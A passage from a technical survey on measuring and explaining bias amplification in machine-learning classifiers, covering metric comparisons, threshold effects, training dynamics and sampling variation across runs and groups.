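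However, SBA doesn't show that the ordinary model strengthened the training correlation. Its baseline is the test set, so the score combines bias the model copied from the training data with any that the learning procedure added. A model that only reproduced a 99% training correlation on a test set that had no such correlation would also score highly.

The weights also work against one of their stated purposes, which is to stop noisy results for rare attributes from dominating. Dividing by the square root of the count gives an attribute with 4 pictures ten times the weight of one with 400. They also make the score depend on the test set's size. In the loan example, counting only favourable outcomes, SBA is 0.10/√100 = 0.01. With 100 times as many applicants and the same rates, it would be 0.001.

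### Opposite changes

Whether a score of zero means that nothing changed depends on how the measure combines its results.

| Measure | Can opposite changes cancel? | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | Yes, in an average over selected pairs | 0.10 |
| Directional score | Yes, in an average over all pairs | 0.10 |
| Multi-attribute scores | No, but reductions also raise the score | 0.10 |
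| Leakage amplification | Yes, within the attacker's overall success | 0.14 |
| DPA | Yes, within the attacker's overall success | 0.11 |
| LIC and DBAC | Yes, across the whole set of captions | Not applicable |
| SBA | No, but reductions also raise the score | 0.01 |

With the 2017 measure or the directional score, an analyst can list the change for each pair instead of averaging them. For the directional score, the list should show all the groups together for each task, because a fall in predicted keyboards among men could mean either that the model associates keyboards less with men or that it misses keyboards in everyone's pictures. The analyst can tell which only by checking the figure for women.

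Measures based on an attacker are harder to break down. Tokas and colleagues give the example of a model that strengthens the link between women and cooking but weakens the one between men and gardening. DPA gives only the net result. An analyst could use DPA to look for bias in unlabelled parts of the pictures, then compare the groups' rates for each task to see which predictions changed and whom they affected.

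## What in training produces the added bias

A measure of added bias shows how much the bias changed, but not why. Part of the cause may be outside the fitted model, in the threshold that turns its scores into decisions.

### The threshold

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants in the past, and knows only each applicant's sex. The most accurate score it can compute is 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. With a cut-off of 0.50, the company hires every man and no women, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 1. The lender who knew only each applicant's group widened a gap in the same way, but started from a much larger difference.

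To isolate the effect of the cut-off, Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement, which is the thresholded decision minus the score:

$$M=\mathbb{1}[S\ge t]-S$$

Here $S$ is a person's score, $t$ is the threshold, and the first term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The margin complement is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for every man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for every woman. Each person's decision is the score plus the margin complement, so the gaps between the groups' averages add up in the same way:

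$$D_{\hat Y}=D_S+D_M$$

In the hiring example, this is 1 = 0.02 + 0.98. The score accounts for the 0.02 that was already in the records, and the threshold accounts for the other 0.98.

If the average score in each group equals that group's rate of favourable labels, $D_S$ equals the label disparity, and all the added bias comes from the threshold. An unpenalised logistic regression that includes an intercept and the sensitive attribute, for example, always meets this condition on its training data.

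A threshold can also narrow a gap. If everyone in one group scored 0.9 and everyone in the other scored 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 would approve them all. The 0.3 gap in scores would disappear from the decisions, because counting each approval as 1 would add 0.1 to the first group's scores and 0.4 to the second's. These additions are the margin complements.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plecko and Bareinboim then distinguish three pathways between the sensitive attribute and the decision. Gender might affect hiring directly, or indirectly by influencing a mediator such as qualifications. It might also be associated with a confounder that it doesn't influence, such as age, and they call the resulting difference spurious.

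Write $w$ for women and $m$ for men. Let $h_g(a,b)$ be the share of the actual members of group $g$ whom the company would hire if it treated them as members of group $a$ and they had the mediators they would have had in group $b$. With the signs arranged so that the effects add up to the gap, they are

$$\text{direct}=h_w(m,w)-h_w(w,w)$$

$$\text{indirect}=h_w(m,m)-h_w(m,w)$$

$$\text{spurious}=h_m(m,m)-h_w(m,m)$$

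The direct effect is the change that would occur if the company treated its female applicants as men but left their qualifications alone. The indirect effect is the further change if they also had the qualifications they would have had as men. The spurious effect is the remaining difference between them and the actual men. Since every decision is a score plus a margin complement, each effect splits into a part from the score and a part from the threshold.

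In an invented example, 50% of the women and 70% of the men applying to a company have a relevant qualification. An unqualified woman has a 0.28 chance of a favourable label. Being qualified adds 0.20 and being a man adds 0.05, so the four possible scores are 0.28 for unqualified women, 0.33 for unqualified men, 0.48 for qualified women and 0.53 for qualified men. With a cut-off of 0.50, the company hires only the qualified men.

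| Pathway | Gap in the labels | Added by the threshold | Gap in the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Indirect | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Spurious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The direct and indirect effects are similar in the labels, but the threshold adds nearly three times as much to the direct effect as to the indirect one. Gender itself has a small influence in the records, but it determines whether a qualified applicant gets the job.

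This analysis depends on strong assumptions. The attribute must have only two values and must not influence the confounders, and the records must include every common cause of the attribute, the mediators and the outcome. If the records omit a mediator, its influence appears as part of the direct effect. The score must also be the true probability of a favourable label given all the recorded variables, because otherwise the gap in scores may not match the gap in labels. For less accurate scores, Plecko and Bareinboim add a third part to each effect, which measures how far the score departs from the true probability.

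One test of the method used 2018 census data on US government employees. It considered a hypothetical department that pays a starting bonus to recruits whose predicted chance of earning more than the median, $50,000, is at least 50%. Gender had a strong direct effect in favour of men in the salary data, and the threshold added to it. The indirect effect also favoured men, but the threshold's contribution to it was not statistically significant, and neither were the spurious effects. Since about half of employees earn more than the median, this example shows that a threshold can amplify a gap even when the outcome is common.

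The effects can also run in opposite directions. Using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, Plecko and Bareinboim predicted which patients would die in hospital or stay longer than ten days, and assumed that the half with the highest scores would remain in the most acute unit. The direct effect made Black patients less likely to remain there, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely to, and the threshold contributed to all three. A single figure for the added bias would have combined these into one net change. Even the direct effect is hard to interpret, because the length of a stay partly reflects how the staff treated the patient.

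### Recalibrating a gender classifier

An experiment on COCO shows how much a threshold can matter. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 0.040 on the 2017 measure. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that it predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed men. They kept the model but used a validation set to choose a new threshold, so that the share of pictures classified as showing men matched the actual share. The score on the test set fell to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own remedy reduced it only to 0.021.

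Only the threshold changed, so the original threshold caused nearly all of the measured amplification. The size of the effect is consistent with this, since an excess of 4.4 percentage points in predictions of "man", spread evenly over the objects, would raise men's share of each object by about 0.044. The score therefore seems to have reflected a general tendency to predict "man" more than it reflected a stronger link between men and particular objects. The recalibrated model could still have had such links, because increases for some objects can cancel decreases for others in the 2017 measure.

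### Is the threshold part of the learning procedure?

Plecko and Bareinboim attribute the bias added by the threshold to the optimisation procedure. If the scores are accurate, a cut-off of 0.5 minimises errors, so a developer who aims for the highest accuracy has in effect already chosen it. One could argue instead that a threshold chosen after training shouldn't count as part of learning, because a lender can change it without retraining the model, and the same model would have a different added bias at every setting.

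It is more informative to report the two contributions separately:

$$\text{added bias}=(D_S-D_Y)+(D_{\hat Y}-D_S)$$

Suppose the loan model's average score were 0.62 in group A and 0.38 in group B, a gap of 0.24. Fitting the model would then have added 0.04 to the label disparity of 0.20, and the threshold would have added the other 0.16. Retraining the model to produce fairer scores could then remove only a small part of the problem.

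The distinction could also matter in law. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may sometimes use a characteristic that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two versions of this defence, weak and strong business necessity. Both allow the scores to reproduce a difference found in the outcomes, but only the strong version allows the threshold to add to it. They argue that regulators should specify which version applies.

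A lender could remove the threshold's contribution, on average, by approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score. But the lender who knew only the applicants' groups would then judge 52% of them correctly instead of 60%, and two applicants with identical records could receive different decisions. Using a separate threshold for each group would avoid the randomness but make the decision depend directly on group membership, which Plecko and Bareinboim count as an additional direct effect.

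### The most accurate classifier

The hiring example is extreme because the company knows only each applicant's gender. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) worked out what happens when a classifier has useful features. They define bias amplification without reference to groups, as the rate at which a classifier predicts class 1 minus the rate at which class 1 occurs. If we calculate this difference for each group and subtract one result from the other, we get the added bias as measured by subtraction.

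Their formula assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class, with the same spread in both classes, and that the features are independent once the class is known. Let $p$ be the share of people in class 1. Let $D$ be the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations and combined over all the features. The most accurate possible classifier predicts class 1 at the rate

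$$\Pr(\hat Y=1)=1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the classes are equally common, the classifier predicts each half the time. Otherwise it predicts the more common class too often, and the excess grows as the features become less informative.

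The formula can be applied separately to two groups whose rates of favourable labels are 60% and 40%, as in the loan example. The table assumes that the classifier knows each person's group and that the features are equally informative for both groups.

| Distance between classes ($D$) | Accuracy | Favourable predictions in A | Favourable predictions in B | Prediction disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
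| 0 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 71% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 85% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 93% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0.21 |

The first row shows the lender who knows only each applicant's group. Better features bring the disparity down towards the 0.20 in the labels. Each classifier is the best possible one for its features, so no row involves a mistake in training. Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, meaning that removing it would reduce accuracy.

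Differences in the quality of the features can create a gap between groups even when the labels have none. Suppose 40% of each group have favourable labels, but $D$ is 2 in group A and 1 in group B, perhaps because the lender has shorter credit histories for B. The most accurate classifier would approve 38.4% of A and 32.5% of B. Collecting better information about group B would both reduce the disparity and increase accuracy.

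Leino and colleagues checked the formula on real data that roughly fit its assumptions. In a drug consumption dataset, where 78% of people belonged to the more common class and $D$ was only 0.86, the classifier predicted that class 12 percentage points too often. In a breast cancer dataset, where 63% belonged to the more common class and $D$ was 1.81, the excess was 2 points. The formula gives about 16 and 3 points, which is approximately right for both.

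### Too much weight on weak features

Leino and colleagues also identified a kind of amplification that developers can remove without losing accuracy. It arises from stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. They found that this method gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative when training data is limited.

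An experiment with artificial data showed that training can add bias by giving weak features too much weight. Both classes were equally common, so the best classifier would have added no bias. Each class had one strong feature, but all the weak features were evidence for class 1. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent predicted class 1 too often. With 1,000 weak features, the excess was 24.1 percentage points. The extra weight on any one feature was small, but every error made class 1 more likely to be predicted, so the errors added up.

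In these artificial data, the excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the researchers increased the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples. It also depended on the training method. A support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, had the same bias when trained by stochastic gradient descent but little when trained with a different algorithm. Logistic regression also had less bias with a different algorithm.

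The evidence from real data is less direct. One of the remedies keeps only the features that most influence the model's output, and chooses how many to keep to minimise the bias without lowering accuracy. For a network that predicted whether people in celebrity photographs were labelled "attractive", this cut the excess from 7.7 to 0.2 percentage points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On data about prostate cancer, the excess fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%.

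These results prove that a less biased model existed, but not that an imbalance of weak features caused the original model's bias. In the celebrity network, 50.2% of the features pointed towards the more common class, so there was almost no imbalance. On the artificial data, where weak features were known to be the cause, the same remedy reduced the excess bias only from 24.1 to 23.6 points. A standard penalty that drives many weights to zero reduced it to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%.

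Leino and colleagues measured bias toward classes, not between demographic groups. If the celebrity network overpredicted "attractive" by the same amount for men and women, it would have added no disparity between them. Weak features could create a disparity if many of them were proxies for group membership, such as an applicant's name, neighbourhood and hobbies. A model that gave each proxy slightly too much weight would rely heavily on group membership overall.

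The choice of training algorithm also matters for neural networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a widely used alternative that adjusts the step size for each weight. On artificial data, gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes, whereas Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on several datasets with misleading correlations. The paper measures accuracy on new data rather than added bias, so it only suggests that the choice of algorithm could affect added bias.

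### Planting a bias in pictures

In real data, many possible causes of added bias vary together. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this by creating artificial groups. In standard collections of small pictures, they randomly assigned half of the object types to a positive class and half to a negative class. They then inverted the colours of some pictures and treated inverted and ordinary pictures as the two groups. A network could tell inverted pictures from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 96% on CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object).

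To introduce a bias of strength $\varepsilon$, Hall and colleagues inverted positive pictures with probability $0.5-\varepsilon$ and negative ones with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, 80% of ordinary pictures and 20% of inverted ones are positive, a label disparity of 0.60. The networks had to predict whether a picture was positive or negative. Hall and colleagues measured the group-to-task directional score, which in this set-up is half the added bias found by subtraction. They averaged most results over 20 random assignments of the objects.

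| What they varied | Range | Effect on the directional score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bias ($\varepsilon$) | 0 to 0.5 | Positive for intermediate values, with a peak at a lower $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-100 than on Fashion MNIST |
| Depth of the network | 8 to 110 layers | Fell, then rose |
| Width of the network | 4 to 64 channels in the first layer | Fell, then rose |
| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Lowest at 0.00052 |
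| Amount of training data | 10% to 100% | Rose, then fell |
| Training time | Up to 500 passes through the data | Highest early, then fell, with a slight rise near the end |

Hall and colleagues set each of these factors themselves, so the experiments show that the factors affect amplification, at least for these pictures and networks. The result for $\varepsilon=0$ is an exception. Hall and colleagues explain the score of zero by saying there was no bias to amplify, but with two classes and balanced labels the directional score is zero whatever the model does. At the other extreme, the labels already differ as much as possible between the groups, so any error can only narrow the gap, and the score on CIFAR-100 was negative.

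The causes of these effects are less certain than the effects themselves. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can use both the object and the inversion, which makes its predictions more confident. For the smallest training sets, they suggest that the networks memorised accidental patterns and never learned the planted correlation. But they kept the number of training steps constant, so a network with a tenth of the data saw each picture ten times as often. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having fewer pictures from the effect of seeing each one more often.

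Overconfidence was only weakly correlated with bias amplification. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. As networks grew larger, overconfidence rose throughout, but amplification first fell and then rose. Overconfidence in itself can't have caused the amplification, because a developer can reduce overconfidence without changing any of the model's decisions. Dividing all the model's raw outputs by the same number before converting them to probabilities moves the probabilities towards the 0.5 threshold but not across it, so the decisions and the directional score stay the same.

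The researchers couldn't set accuracy directly, so its link to amplification is also only a correlation. A more accurate model can add less bias, but higher accuracy doesn't always mean less amplification. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width even after amplification had started to increase, and the weight decay that gave the best accuracy was 0.00019, well below the 0.00052 that minimised amplification. Tuning the model only for accuracy would therefore have left some avoidable bias.

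### Easy groups and difficult classes

Hall and colleagues had a better-tested explanation for the effect of training time. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the networks quickly became accurate on pictures whose class was the usual one for their group, such as uninverted pictures in the positive class. They started out very inaccurate on the exceptions and improved slowly. This would happen if a network first learned to detect inversion, which predicts the class 80% of the time, and only later learned to recognise the objects.

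To test this, they swapped the class and the group, so that the networks had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the objects defined the groups. The class was now easier to recognise than the group, and the networks reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it.

In a further experiment, they blended two pictures from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten kinds of object. One picture determined the class and the other the group. When the class picture was more visible, the networks reduced the planted bias. As the group picture became more visible, the score rose and eventually became positive. Together with the swap, this is good evidence that the relative difficulty of the two tasks is a cause of amplification.

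At one end of this range, where only the picture for the group is visible, a network is in the same position as the lender who knows only the applicants' groups, and the most accurate rule is to predict each group's usual class. At the other end, where only the picture for the class is visible, errors are unrelated to the group and tend to narrow the gap, as random errors do. Between these ends, some of the amplification may therefore come from the threshold and not from a failure to learn. Hall and colleagues scored only the final decisions, so their results don't separate these two causes.

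Early in training, however, the network hasn't yet learned to use information that is present in the picture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when this happens in a very simple model. Each example has a core feature of strength $\beta_c$, which always matches the class, and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$, which matches it with probability $\alpha$. The model follows the spurious feature first if

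$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

The first step of gradient descent shows why. If all the weights start at zero, each one changes in proportion to the average product of its feature and the class, with the classes coded as −1 and 1. This product is $\beta_c$ for the core feature and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$ for the spurious feature, because the cases where the spurious feature misleads cancel some of those where it helps. In Hall and colleagues' main example, $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the spurious feature would need to be at least 1.67 times as strong as the core feature for its weight to change as much in this step. If $\alpha$ were 0.95, it would need to be only 1.11 times as strong.

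Simulations with a linear model agreed with the condition. They tracked the loss on examples where the spurious feature misleads, which is related to added bias but not the same. The model also has a core feature that is always right, which is rare in real data, so training should eventually correct a classifier that relies on the spurious feature.

### Small groups and slow correction

Correction can take a long time if one group is small. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, divide the total loss into the majority's part and the minority's part:

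$$L(\theta)=L_1(\theta)+L_0(\theta)$$

The total loss of a model with weights $\theta$ includes the majority's part, $L_1$, and the minority's part, $L_0$. If $L_0$ changes little as the weights change, almost every step that reduces the total loss also reduces $L_1$. Under certain smoothness conditions, each solution that works for both groups provably has a nearby counterpart that ignores the minority, called a stereotypical predictor. The total loss is almost flat near this predictor, so gradient descent moves slowly there.

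They tested this on an image task in which the minority made up about 3% of the examples. They first trained a network on the majority alone, then continued with everyone included. The network took an average of 469 more passes through the data to reach the corresponding solution for everyone, although its weights changed by only 0.6% of their size in total. This measures the time needed to leave the stereotypical predictor, where the researchers deliberately started, and ordinary training might take a different route. The result still illustrates why a nearly constant loss doesn't mean that a model has finished learning about a small group.

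This supports part of Wang and colleagues' explanation for the scoring of English learners, whose rare high-scoring answers had little weight in the loss. It also suggests an easy test, in which a developer continues training after the overall loss levels off and checks whether the smaller group's error rates keep changing.

### Amplification without a smaller group

Neither a small group nor a misleading correlation is necessary for a model to widen a gap in errors. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, studied ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, including a version that behaves like a simplified neural network. They compared one model trained on both groups with separate models for each. Write $R_g$ for the expected test error in group $g$, $f$ for the shared model and $f_g$ for the group's own model. Their measure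 is

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{\left|R_2(f)-R_1(f)\right|}{\left|R_2(f_2)-R_1(f_1)\right|}$$

A value above 1 means sharing a model widens the gap in test error. If separate models had errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and a shared model had errors of 0.10 and 0.15, the value would be 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. The ratio becomes unstable when the separate models are almost equally accurate, because the denominator is then close to zero.

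The theory predicts amplification even when the groups are equal in size and there are no spurious correlations, and it closely matched simulations. In simulations with three features for every four training examples, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap, and smaller models generally reduced it. For the larger models, a weaker penalty or longer training increased the amplification. With a strong penalty or very short training, the ratio was close to 1.

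Subramonian and colleagues' result agrees with Hall and colleagues' finding that large networks with too little weight decay amplify bias more, but it doesn't reproduce their finding that heavy penalties and short training can also increase it. But the two studies measure different things. Hall and colleagues planted a correlation between group and class and compared rates of predictions with rates of labels, while Subramonian and colleagues compared errors with the errors of separate models.

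The choice of baseline had a large effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. Each digit was coloured red or green at random, then 5% of the red digits' training labels and 25% of the green digits' were corrupted. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A network trained on both colours was about equally accurate on each, because it could apply what it learned from the cleaner red examples to the green ones. Measured against the separate networks, which had a larger gap in accuracy, the shared network reduced the bias.

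## Sampling error and variation between training runs

An added bias of 0.20 measured on 200 applicants is an estimate. The same model would give a different figure for another 200 applicants, retraining on the same data would produce a slightly different model, and a new training set could also change the result. An analyst has to check these sources of variation separately, because testing more applicants doesn't show how much the result depends on the training run.

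### A confidence interval for one model

The calculation can use the matched differences from Yu and colleagues' test, meaning each applicant's prediction minus their label. The standard error of the added bias, the typical size of its sampling error, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{(\text{FP}_g+\text{FN}_g)-(\text{FP}_g-\text{FN}_g)^2}{n_g}}$$

where $\text{FP}_g$ and $\text{FN}_g$ are shares of everyone in group $g$, as before, and $n_g$ is the number of people in it. The numerator is the variance of the differences, which is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 in each group. The standard error is therefore 0.062, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32. The model very probably widens the gap among applicants like these, but the widening could be 8 percentage points or 32.

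Without the matching, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.39. Even with it, detecting a small added bias requires a large sample. If a model makes errors on 20% of each group, distinguishing an added bias of 0.02 from zero takes about 3,800 people per group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the loan model's added bias, that distance would be 0.08. This is a cautious figure rather than a better estimate, and a score of zero may only mean that the sample was small.

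Even a fixed model can give different results on different hardware or software. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a language model with 24 billion parameters on an employment classification task, first at full numerical precision and then in a compressed format. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.057 to 0.042, enough to pass a test with a limit of 0.05. However, whenever a change in format reversed a pass or a fail, the confidence interval for sampling error already included the limit, so an analyst could have known that the result was too close to call.

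### Training the same model again

Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. The test labels stay the same from run to run, so any change in the prediction disparity from retraining changes the added bias by the same amount.

Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image network five times each to predict whether photographs of celebrities had the label "young" or "big nose". The networks' ranking by average precision, a measure of accuracy, was consistent. But the 95% intervals for the group-to-task score overlapped, so the experiment couldn't establish which network amplified bias least. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 reported at least one result without error bars.

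Their masking experiment on COCO shows how much scores can vary between training runs. If the group-to-task scores for unmasked pictures (0.0009 ± 0.0017) follow a normal distribution, at least a quarter of single runs would give a negative score, so someone who trained only once could easily have concluded that the network reduced the bias. Scores for single objects varied more. With a noisy mask, the task-to-group score for microwaves was 13.0 ± 13.3 percentage points.

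The order of the training examples seems to cause most of the variation between training runs. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks 50 times per setting to predict income from US census data. The gap in error rates between men and women varied much more than the F1 score. When runs shared an order but had different starting weights, their demographic parity gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.96. When runs had the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.03. Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest group in the data.

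Ganesh and colleagues also found that the gap in error rates varied about as much within a run as between runs. They suggest measuring it at many late stages of one run instead of retraining. That worked for a small network that kept training long after its accuracy had levelled off. If the updates shrink towards zero near the end of training, as they often do for large models, the late versions will be nearly identical, and the gap will vary less among them than it does between runs.

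In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with six seeds and compared error rates between groups. They had no baseline disparity, so they measured gaps rather than added bias. On speech similar to the training data, the overall error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points across seeds. For Black speakers in another dataset, it varied by 4.68 points, more than the 1.76-point width of the usual sampling interval for one run.

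They also varied how much the model compressed the audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%, but compression mattered far more for gaps by gender and age. The seed had less influence on most measures when the training data was more varied and about twice as large. The amount of variation therefore has to be measured for each task. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested language models for cognitive biases using three seeds and found that bias scores varied only somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test.

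One trained model is weak evidence about a learning procedure because it doesn't show how much the added bias varies between training runs. Suppose the added bias from the lender's procedure has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. The standard error for the procedure's average, estimated from one run, is then $\sqrt{0.062^2+0.08^2}=0.10$, and the interval extends from about 0 to 0.40. With only one run, testing more applicants couldn't bring the standard error below 0.08. Averaging ten runs, all tested on the same 200 applicants, would reduce it to 0.067 or less.

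Ginjala and colleagues found the same limit when they expanded a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The sampling interval for the accent gap became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Most of the variation between seeds reflected changes in overall accuracy, though this was not true of the ethnicity gap.

Runs with different seeds share a training set, so to learn whether a result holds for another sample, an analyst has to draw new people for both training and testing and repeat the whole procedure. Five-fold cross-validation, which Bian and colleagues used for HFM, does this only partly. Any two of its training sets share three-quarters of their rows, so the five results tend to vary less than results from five fresh samples would.

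### Maxima and small groups

Differential fairness uses the largest log ratio of outcome rates between any two groups, and sampling error pushes that maximum upwards. Suppose a model approves each person with a probability of 50%, whatever their group. With two groups of 500, the observed rates will typically differ by two or three percentage points. With 20 groups of 50, the highest rate will be about 63% on average and the lowest about 37%. That gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.54, well above the 0.223 that corresponds to the 80% rule, although the true value is zero.

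Subtracting the $\epsilon$ of the labels doesn't necessarily remove this error, because ratios are noisier when outcomes are rarer. Suppose there are 20 groups of 100, and in every group the true rate is 24% for favourable labels and 10% for favourable predictions. Sampling error alone would give an average $\epsilon$ of about 0.7 for the labels and 1.2 for the predictions. An analyst would report an amplification of 0.5 for a model that treats all the groups alike. This could realistically happen in practice, because models often predict rare outcomes less often than they occur, as LightGBM did on the income data.

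Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest difference and the largest ratio. They divided about 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, and the estimates of every summary were too high on average. The standard way to calculate an interval for such a summary is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the people in the data. In one simulation, a model was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people, but the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups missed the true value, zero, in all 1,000 trials.

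The intervals failed because the original sample had already exaggerated the differences and resampling added more noise. Lum and colleagues subtracted an estimate of both errors, and the corrected intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time. When the groups really did differ, the correction raised the share of intervals containing the true value from 15.4% to 94.9%. The correction applies only to the variance, and the largest ratio has no equally simple one.

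Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, instead estimate each group's rate with help from the other groups. Dividing the Adult data by gender, nationality and race leaves one group with only five people. Their hierarchical model first predicts the log-odds of a favourable outcome from the separate attributes, so data on all women and all Black people contribute to the estimate for Black women. It then lets each group depart from that prediction:

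$$\gamma_j\sim\text{Normal}(\beta^{\top}s_j+c,\ \sigma),\qquad \Pr(Y=1\mid s_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ lists the attributes of group $j$, $\beta$ and $c$ are the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression, and $\sigma$ controls how far groups tend to depart from it. If a group is large, its data can move its estimate far from the regression's prediction, while the estimate for a group of five people stays close to that prediction. The method gives a range of plausible values for $\epsilon$ as well as a single estimate.

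To test this, they estimated $\epsilon$ from 1% of each dataset and compared the results with estimates from the full data. The table shows the average error.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Observed rates with smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

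The hierarchical model was much better than the observed rates on Adult and moderately better on COMPAS. The neural network did worse than the observed rates on both, so a Bayesian method helps only if its model suits the data. The "true" value in this comparison was the median of all the methods' estimates on the full data, which could itself be too high.

Amplification was harder to estimate than $\epsilon$ because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. With small samples, some methods estimated that the model had increased the bias and others that it had reduced it, but with the full data, all of them estimated an increase. For the COMPAS tool itself, the hierarchical model estimated amplification at around 0.5, with a 50% probability that it was between 0.35 and 0.65.

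Borrowing information from other groups can hide discrimination specific to one small group, which is what an intersectional measure is meant to find. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, prefer hypothesis tests and make the burden of proof explicit. An optimist accepts a model unless the data show that it performs below a chosen standard for some group. A pessimist rejects it until the data show that it meets the standard for every group. With very small groups, the optimist will accept almost any model and the pessimist will reject almost all of them.

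Some groups are too small for any test to show that a model disadvantages them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate that if a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant. Under equal treatment, the model would refuse all 35 with a probability of $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%.

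### Set distances and sample size

HFM's value can also depend on the number of people, $n$, even without sampling error. Adding people to one group can shorten, but never lengthen, the nearest-neighbour distances of people in the other group. If the data are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, a typical distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. The score stays the same only if the distances computed with labels and those computed with predictions shrink by the same factor.

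In an invented example, group A has two people at each of the feature values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, one with a favourable label and one without. Group B has the same pairs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. A sample ten times as large has feature values between 0 and 1 that are a tenth as far apart.

| | 10 people per group | 100 people per group |
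|---|---|---|
| Added bias by subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every distance with labels | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Every distance with predictions | 1.005 | 1.000 |
| Maximum and average HFM | 2.31 | 4.61 |

The score doubles even though the model treats people the same way. With labels, each person's closest match in the other group gets closer as the sample grows, but with predictions, the opposite outcomes keep everyone at least 1 away from their match.

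With many features, the distances shrink more slowly as the sample grows. In 98 dimensions, ten times as many evenly spread people would shorten a typical distance by only about 2%. This could still matter, because the HFM scores on the income data correspond to changes of a similar size. The maximum can also increase, since a larger sample is more likely to include an outlier that determines both distances.

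Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set is four times as large as its test set, so a difference between training and test scores could come from overfitting or from the difference in sample size. An analyst can reduce this problem by drawing many random subsets of equal size from each set and comparing the average scores. The ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable because each resample leaves out about 37% of the people and repeats others, which lengthens many of the distances.

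### Training labels or test labels as the baseline

The choice of baseline determines which of these variations enter the score. Zhao and colleagues compared predictions on test pictures with labels from the training set. Wang and Russakovsky used the training set only to decide whether a group and task were positively correlated, and calculated the changes from test labels. The two approaches are related by

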